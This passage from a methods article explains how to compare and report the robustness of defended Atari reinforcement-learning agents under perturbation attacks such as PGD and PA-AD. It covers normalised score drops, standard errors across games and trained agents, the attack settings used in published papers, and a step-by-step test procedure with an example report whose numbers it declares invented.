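The scores may not cover the same amount of play. Fischer and colleagues attribute their large spread on BankHeist and RoadRunner to an agent that usually masters only the first level, then reaches the next level in the next episode and scores close to zero. A level would not carry over if each episode restarted the game, so their episodes may have ended before the game did, for example at a lost life. RS-DQN's BankHeist scores, with an average of 239 and a standard deviation of 253, fit this alternating pattern. If half the episodes scored twice the average and half scored zero, the standard deviation would equal the average.

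Dividing by the clean score removes most of this difference in scale. The undefended BankHeist agents then look much alike in all three papers.

| Test of an undefended DQN on BankHeist | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, 4 steps | 222 | 3.3 | 98.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 steps | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 95.7% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 10 steps | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 97.8% |

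The last two rows are not independent, since Oikarinen and colleagues tested the DQN that Zhang and colleagues had released.

RS-DQN's 20% drop is also very uncertain. The 48-point loss has a standard error of 87, so the true loss could be zero or much larger. With scores this variable, a 48-point loss would reach two standard errors only with about 200 games per condition, instead of 15.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of SA-DQN, one on perturbations found by PGD and one on computed bounds for the network's outputs. The copied RS-DQN agents were also trained on perturbations, so the PGD version matches them more closely. The table gives the normalised drops.

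| Game | RS-DQN, trained on perturbations | SA-DQN, trained on perturbations | SA-DQN, trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Freeway | 1.2% | 30.1% | 0% |
| BankHeist | 20.1% | 19.2% | 0.2% |
| RoadRunner | 52.5% | 40.1% | −0.2% |

Neither perturbation-trained defence is clearly better. RS-DQN was much more robust on Freeway, though the attack used fewer steps, and the other differences are small or noisy. SA-DQN's clear advantage comes from the version trained on bounds. Fischer and colleagues also trained a version of RS-DQN on bounds, but reported only its clean scores and the size of change it could provably withstand, so the later papers had no scores under attack to copy.

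### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

For the undefended BankHeist DQN, Zhang and colleagues report a clean score of 1,308.4 ± 24.1 and Oikarinen and colleagues report 1,325.5 ± 5.7. The second figure looks four times as precise, but the two teams used the sign differently. The 24.1 is a standard deviation, which measures how much single games vary. The 5.7 is a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average:

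standard error = standard deviation / √(number of games)

A standard error of 5.7 over 20 games corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 × √20 = 25.5, close to the other team's 24.1. The other team's standard deviation over 50 games gives a standard error of 3.4, so its average is more precise.

Oikarinen and colleagues label the same figures as standard errors in the main table and as standard deviations in an appendix. The match with the other team's result suggests that the main table is right. A reader who took 5.7 for a standard deviation would calculate a standard error of 1.3 and treat small differences as real.

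With the units clarified, the two tests of this DQN still gave somewhat different results. The clean averages differ by 2.6 standard errors, and the attacked averages, 56.4 and 29.5, differ by seven standard errors. Both teams used ten steps at 1/255, so their test code probably differed, perhaps in the step size or in how games began. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, since the agent lost more than 95% of its score in both tests, but it shows that "ten-step PGD at 1/255" does not fully specify a test.

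Neither kind of figure covers the variation between training runs. Playing more games with one network gives a better estimate of that network's average. It doesn't reveal how another network would score if it had the same training with different random numbers. If A is the standard deviation between trained agents and E the standard deviation between games of one agent, then testing m agents for n games each gives

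standard error = √(A²/m + E²/(mn))

Suppose A is 100 points and E is 25. Playing 50 games with one agent gives a standard error of 100 for the training method as a whole. Playing ten games with each of five agents, still 50 games in total, reduces it to 45. The tester also cannot estimate A from a single agent.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this in their robot experiments by training at least 15 agents per task with PPO and plotting the spread. With another algorithm, they trained 11 and reported the agent with the median score under the strongest attack. Their Atari table instead gives figures over 50 episodes, probably because of training time. The SA-DQN version trained on bounds took about 50 hours per agent on one graphics processor, so training five agents for one game would have taken more than ten days. Oikarinen and colleagues report 17 hours for RADIAL's DQN, including its ordinary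 training, which makes training five agents much more practical.

A large number of test games can also make it easy to overlook how few agents were trained. Schott and colleagues trained three agents per setting on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They tested each agent for 20 episodes at every saved stage of training and averaged the results over the last five stages. Each setting's average therefore covers 300 episodes but only three independently trained agents.

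### Defended agents at larger budgets

The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents were all trained for a budget of 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked them all with the same ten-step attack, at budgets up to 5/255. These scores are much easier to compare than the copied ones because one team produced them all.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Drop at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
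| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 97.0% |
| Pong | RADIAL DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 7.8% |
| Freeway | RADIAL DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 12.3% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 | 8.7% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348.0 | 1,182.5 | 12.4% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL A3C | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 949.0 | 712.0 | 31.3% |
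| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 92.7% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 46.5% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 9.4% |

At 1/255, the Pong agents are tied and the RoadRunner DQNs are within a standard error of each other. At 5/255, SA-DQN has lost nearly all its performance in both games. In Pong, the sharp drop occurs between 3/255 and 5/255, which is consistent with Tekgul and Marchal's results for the same defence.

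On Freeway at 5/255, RADIAL's DQN has a higher attacked score than SA-DQN but also a larger drop, because its clean score was higher. Someone choosing between the agents would prefer RADIAL's for its attacked score, but a report also needs to give the drop to show how much damage the attack did.

Reporting only the drop in score under attack can make a bad agent look perfect. In one variation of RADIAL's training, Oikarinen and colleagues required a wider safety margin between the agent's Q-values. The resulting BankHeist agent scored 896 both without an attack and at all three budgets, and the RoadRunner agent scored 4,870 every time, so both had a drop of zero. The team thinks that training had collapsed to a simple policy with low rewards. Such a policy may depend little on the screen, in which case perturbing the frames would rarely change the agent's actions.

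### Settings in the main papers

The next table lists the settings used in some widely used results and in four papers from 2025 and 2026. "Not in main text" means an appendix may still give the setting. The last row concerns a simulated robot and is included only as a recent example of reporting.

| Paper | Norm and epsilon | Input | Steps | Step size | Decisions attacked | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
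| Fischer and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.004 | 4 frames, 84 × 84 | 1, 4, 50 | ε/k | Not stated, presumably all | 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | L-infinity, 1/255 | 1 frame, 84 × 84 | 10, 50 | Typically ε/K | All | 50 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | L-infinity, 1/255 to 5/255 | 1 frame, 84 × 84 | 10 | Not stated | All | 20 |
| Tekgul and Marchal, FGSM | L-infinity, 0.01 | 4 frames, 84 × 84 | 1 | ε | All | 10 |
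| Sun and colleagues, PGD on Freeway | L-infinity, 1/255 and 15/255 | 84 × 84, stacking not in main text | Not in main text | Not in main text | All | 10 |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, AAT | L2, 1.5, probably on a 0–1 scale | 4 frames, 84 × 84 | One pass through a trained network | Does not apply | All | 10 |
| *CIVA*, Pong | L-infinity, 24/255 | 12,288 pixel values | Search over 32 stored patterns | Does not apply | From step 200 | 5 |
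| Schott and colleagues, HalfCheetah | L2, 0.3 in training, occasionally up to 0.5 | 17 sensor readings | 1 | Full radius | Not in main text | 20 per saved stage, 3 trained agents |

No two rows match in every column. The step size is the setting most often missing from the gradient attacks' rows, even though it determines how much of the budget an attack can use.

The same share of attacked decisions can also involve different numbers of altered frames. Sun and colleagues tested their image-generating attack, SHIFT, on every decision and on a quarter of them. When only a quarter are attacked, the SHIFT-O version shows the agent the true screen for the other three quarters. SHIFT-I keeps showing generated images there so that the false sequence of frames stays consistent, but it stops steering them towards harmful actions.

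On an undefended Freeway agent, cutting the rate to 25% weakened SHIFT-O, with the agent's score under attack rising from 1.2 to 19.6. If anything, the same cut strengthened SHIFT-I, with the score falling from 12.2 to 6.2. Ranking the two attacks "at 25%" would therefore compare them at different levels of interference.

The table omits how the agent picks its actions, which can change the result a lot. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a PPO agent on the ProcGen game CoinRun in two ways, using the same weights. When the agent always took its most probable action, its score on training levels fell from 8.31 to 3.32 at 5/255, a drop of 60%. When it sampled from its probabilities, the score fell from 9.27 to 6.40, a drop of 31%.

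### A procedure for a new test

The order of the following steps matters, because an early mistake, such as a wrong pixel scale, invalidates everything after it.

1. Fix the array and its units. Write down the shape, pixel scale and number format of the array that the attacker changes, and whether the attacker can rewrite older frames in the stack. Run the agent through the test code without an attack. If a published agent doesn't reproduce its published clean score, find the reason before going further.

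2. Fix the games. Play whole games with the original scoring, record how they start, and decide whether the agent samples its actions. Choose the number of games from the spread of scores. SA-DQN's RoadRunner scores have a standard deviation of about 7,400, so detecting a 5% loss at two standard errors takes about 87 games per condition. A loss of that size on BankHeist, where SA-DQN's scores vary by only about ten points, would show up in a handful.

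3. Sweep epsilon. For an undefended DQN, start well below one grey level, because its whole decline may happen there. For a defended agent, start at the budget it trained for and go up until the score reaches the floor. Include one absurdly large budget, such as half the pixel range. An agent that depends on the picture should fail at that point, so if it still scores well, either the attack is broken or the agent hardly uses the picture.

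4. Raise the number of steps and restarts. Try 1, 10, 50 and 200 steps, with steps large enough to carry a pixel across the whole allowed range. Then try 1, 5 and 20 random starts. Stop when two successive increases lower the average score by less than its standard error. If the score never falls at all, change the loss or the source of the gradient before crediting the defence.

5. Add the noise and rounding checks. Measure the return under random noise of the same size as the attack, then under attacked images rounded to whole grey levels within the budget. If rounding removes the damage, the result applies only to an attacker who can write fractions into the network's input.

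6. Run an attack that plans ahead. PA-AD is a reasonable choice, but at five million training frames per run, covering five agents at three budgets takes 75 million frames. A tester who can't afford that can run it only at the budget where the gradient attack begins to lower the score, since a planning attack is most likely to change the conclusion there.

7. Freeze the settings and rerun. Choose the strongest attack at each budget from steps 3 to 6, then run it on new games with every trained agent.

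8. Calculate the normalised drop separately for each trained agent. Average the drops and calculate the interval from the spread between agents. Give the clean and attacked returns alongside.

The fourth step needs the most patience. Oikarinen and colleagues cite work in which better attacks broke 13 published image-classifier defences that had seemed to work. The share of actions an attack changes often gives early warning that the attack is weak. When Sun and colleagues ran PGD against DP-DQN, the Freeway agent that cleans its observations with a diffusion model, the attack changed 3.5% of actions at 1/255 and 3.2% at 15/255. A good attack should change at least as many actions at the larger budget, so PGD was evidently not using the extra budget. Its result at 15/255 is therefore weak evidence that DP-DQN can withstand perturbations of that size.

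The share of changed actions is only a diagnostic. In the same test, PA-AD at 15/255 changed 10.3% of actions, three times as many as PGD, but both attacks left the agent with 29.0 points.

### An example report

Suppose a tester trains five BankHeist agents with a new defence, using the same settings but different random seeds. All numbers in this example are invented. The tester could describe the test as follows.

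| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents | 5 DQNs, trained separately for 6 million decisions each, defended at 1/255 |
| Observation | 4 frames of 84 × 84, whole grey levels, divided by 255 inside the network |
| Games | 50 whole games per agent and condition, original scoring, highest Q-value always chosen |
| Attacker | Knows all weights, changes the whole stack at every decision |
| Budget | L-infinity, 1, 3 and 5 grey levels (1/255, 3/255 and 5/255) |
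| Gradient attack | PGD, 50 steps of ε/10, 10 random starts; 200 steps and 20 starts lowered the score no further |
| Planning attack | PA-AD, 5 million training frames per agent and budget, using the same PGD |
| Rounding | All attacked images rounded to whole grey levels and checked against the budget |
| Final scores | Strongest attack at each budget, rerun on new games |

At three grey levels, PA-AD is the strongest attack, and the five agents score as follows.

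| Agent | Clean return | Attacked return at 3/255 | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 875 | 30% |
| 2 | 1,180 | 590 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,305 | 1,044 | 20% |
| 4 | 1,225 | 735 | 40% |
| 5 | 1,150 | 805 | 30% |
| Average | 1,222 | 810 | 34% |

The five drops have a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so the standard error is 11.4/√5 = 5.1. With five agents, the t distribution has four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean. That gives 34% ± 14 percentage points, or 20% to 48%.

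The tester could have got a much narrower interval by treating all 250 attacked games as independent. If each agent's scores vary by 200 points from game to game, that calculation gives an attacked return of 810 ± 31, compared with 810 ± 209 from the five agents' averages. Readers usually want the wider interval, because it describes what someone else should expect after training a new agent with the same defence, rather than how these five particular networks perform.

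The summary table then covers all the budgets.

| Budget | Random noise | PGD | PA-AD | Drop under the strongest attack, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 1,220 | 1,201 | 1,198 | 2% (0% to 4%) |
| 3 grey levels | 1,190 | 905 | 810 | 34% (20% to 48%) |
| 5 grey levels | 1,120 | 310 | 220 | 82% (70% to 94%) |

These results show that the defence works at the budget used in training but fails well before five grey levels. Noise accounts for little of the loss. Testing with PGD alone would have understated the damage at three grey levels by about 95 points.

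A tester with only one agent can still publish a useful result if the claim is about that agent and not about the training method. Releasing the weights, the attack code and the score of every game helps with either kind of claim. Oikarinen and colleagues could measure SA-DQN at 3/255 and 5/255 because its developers had released their agents, while RS-DQN's entries at those budgets are still blank.
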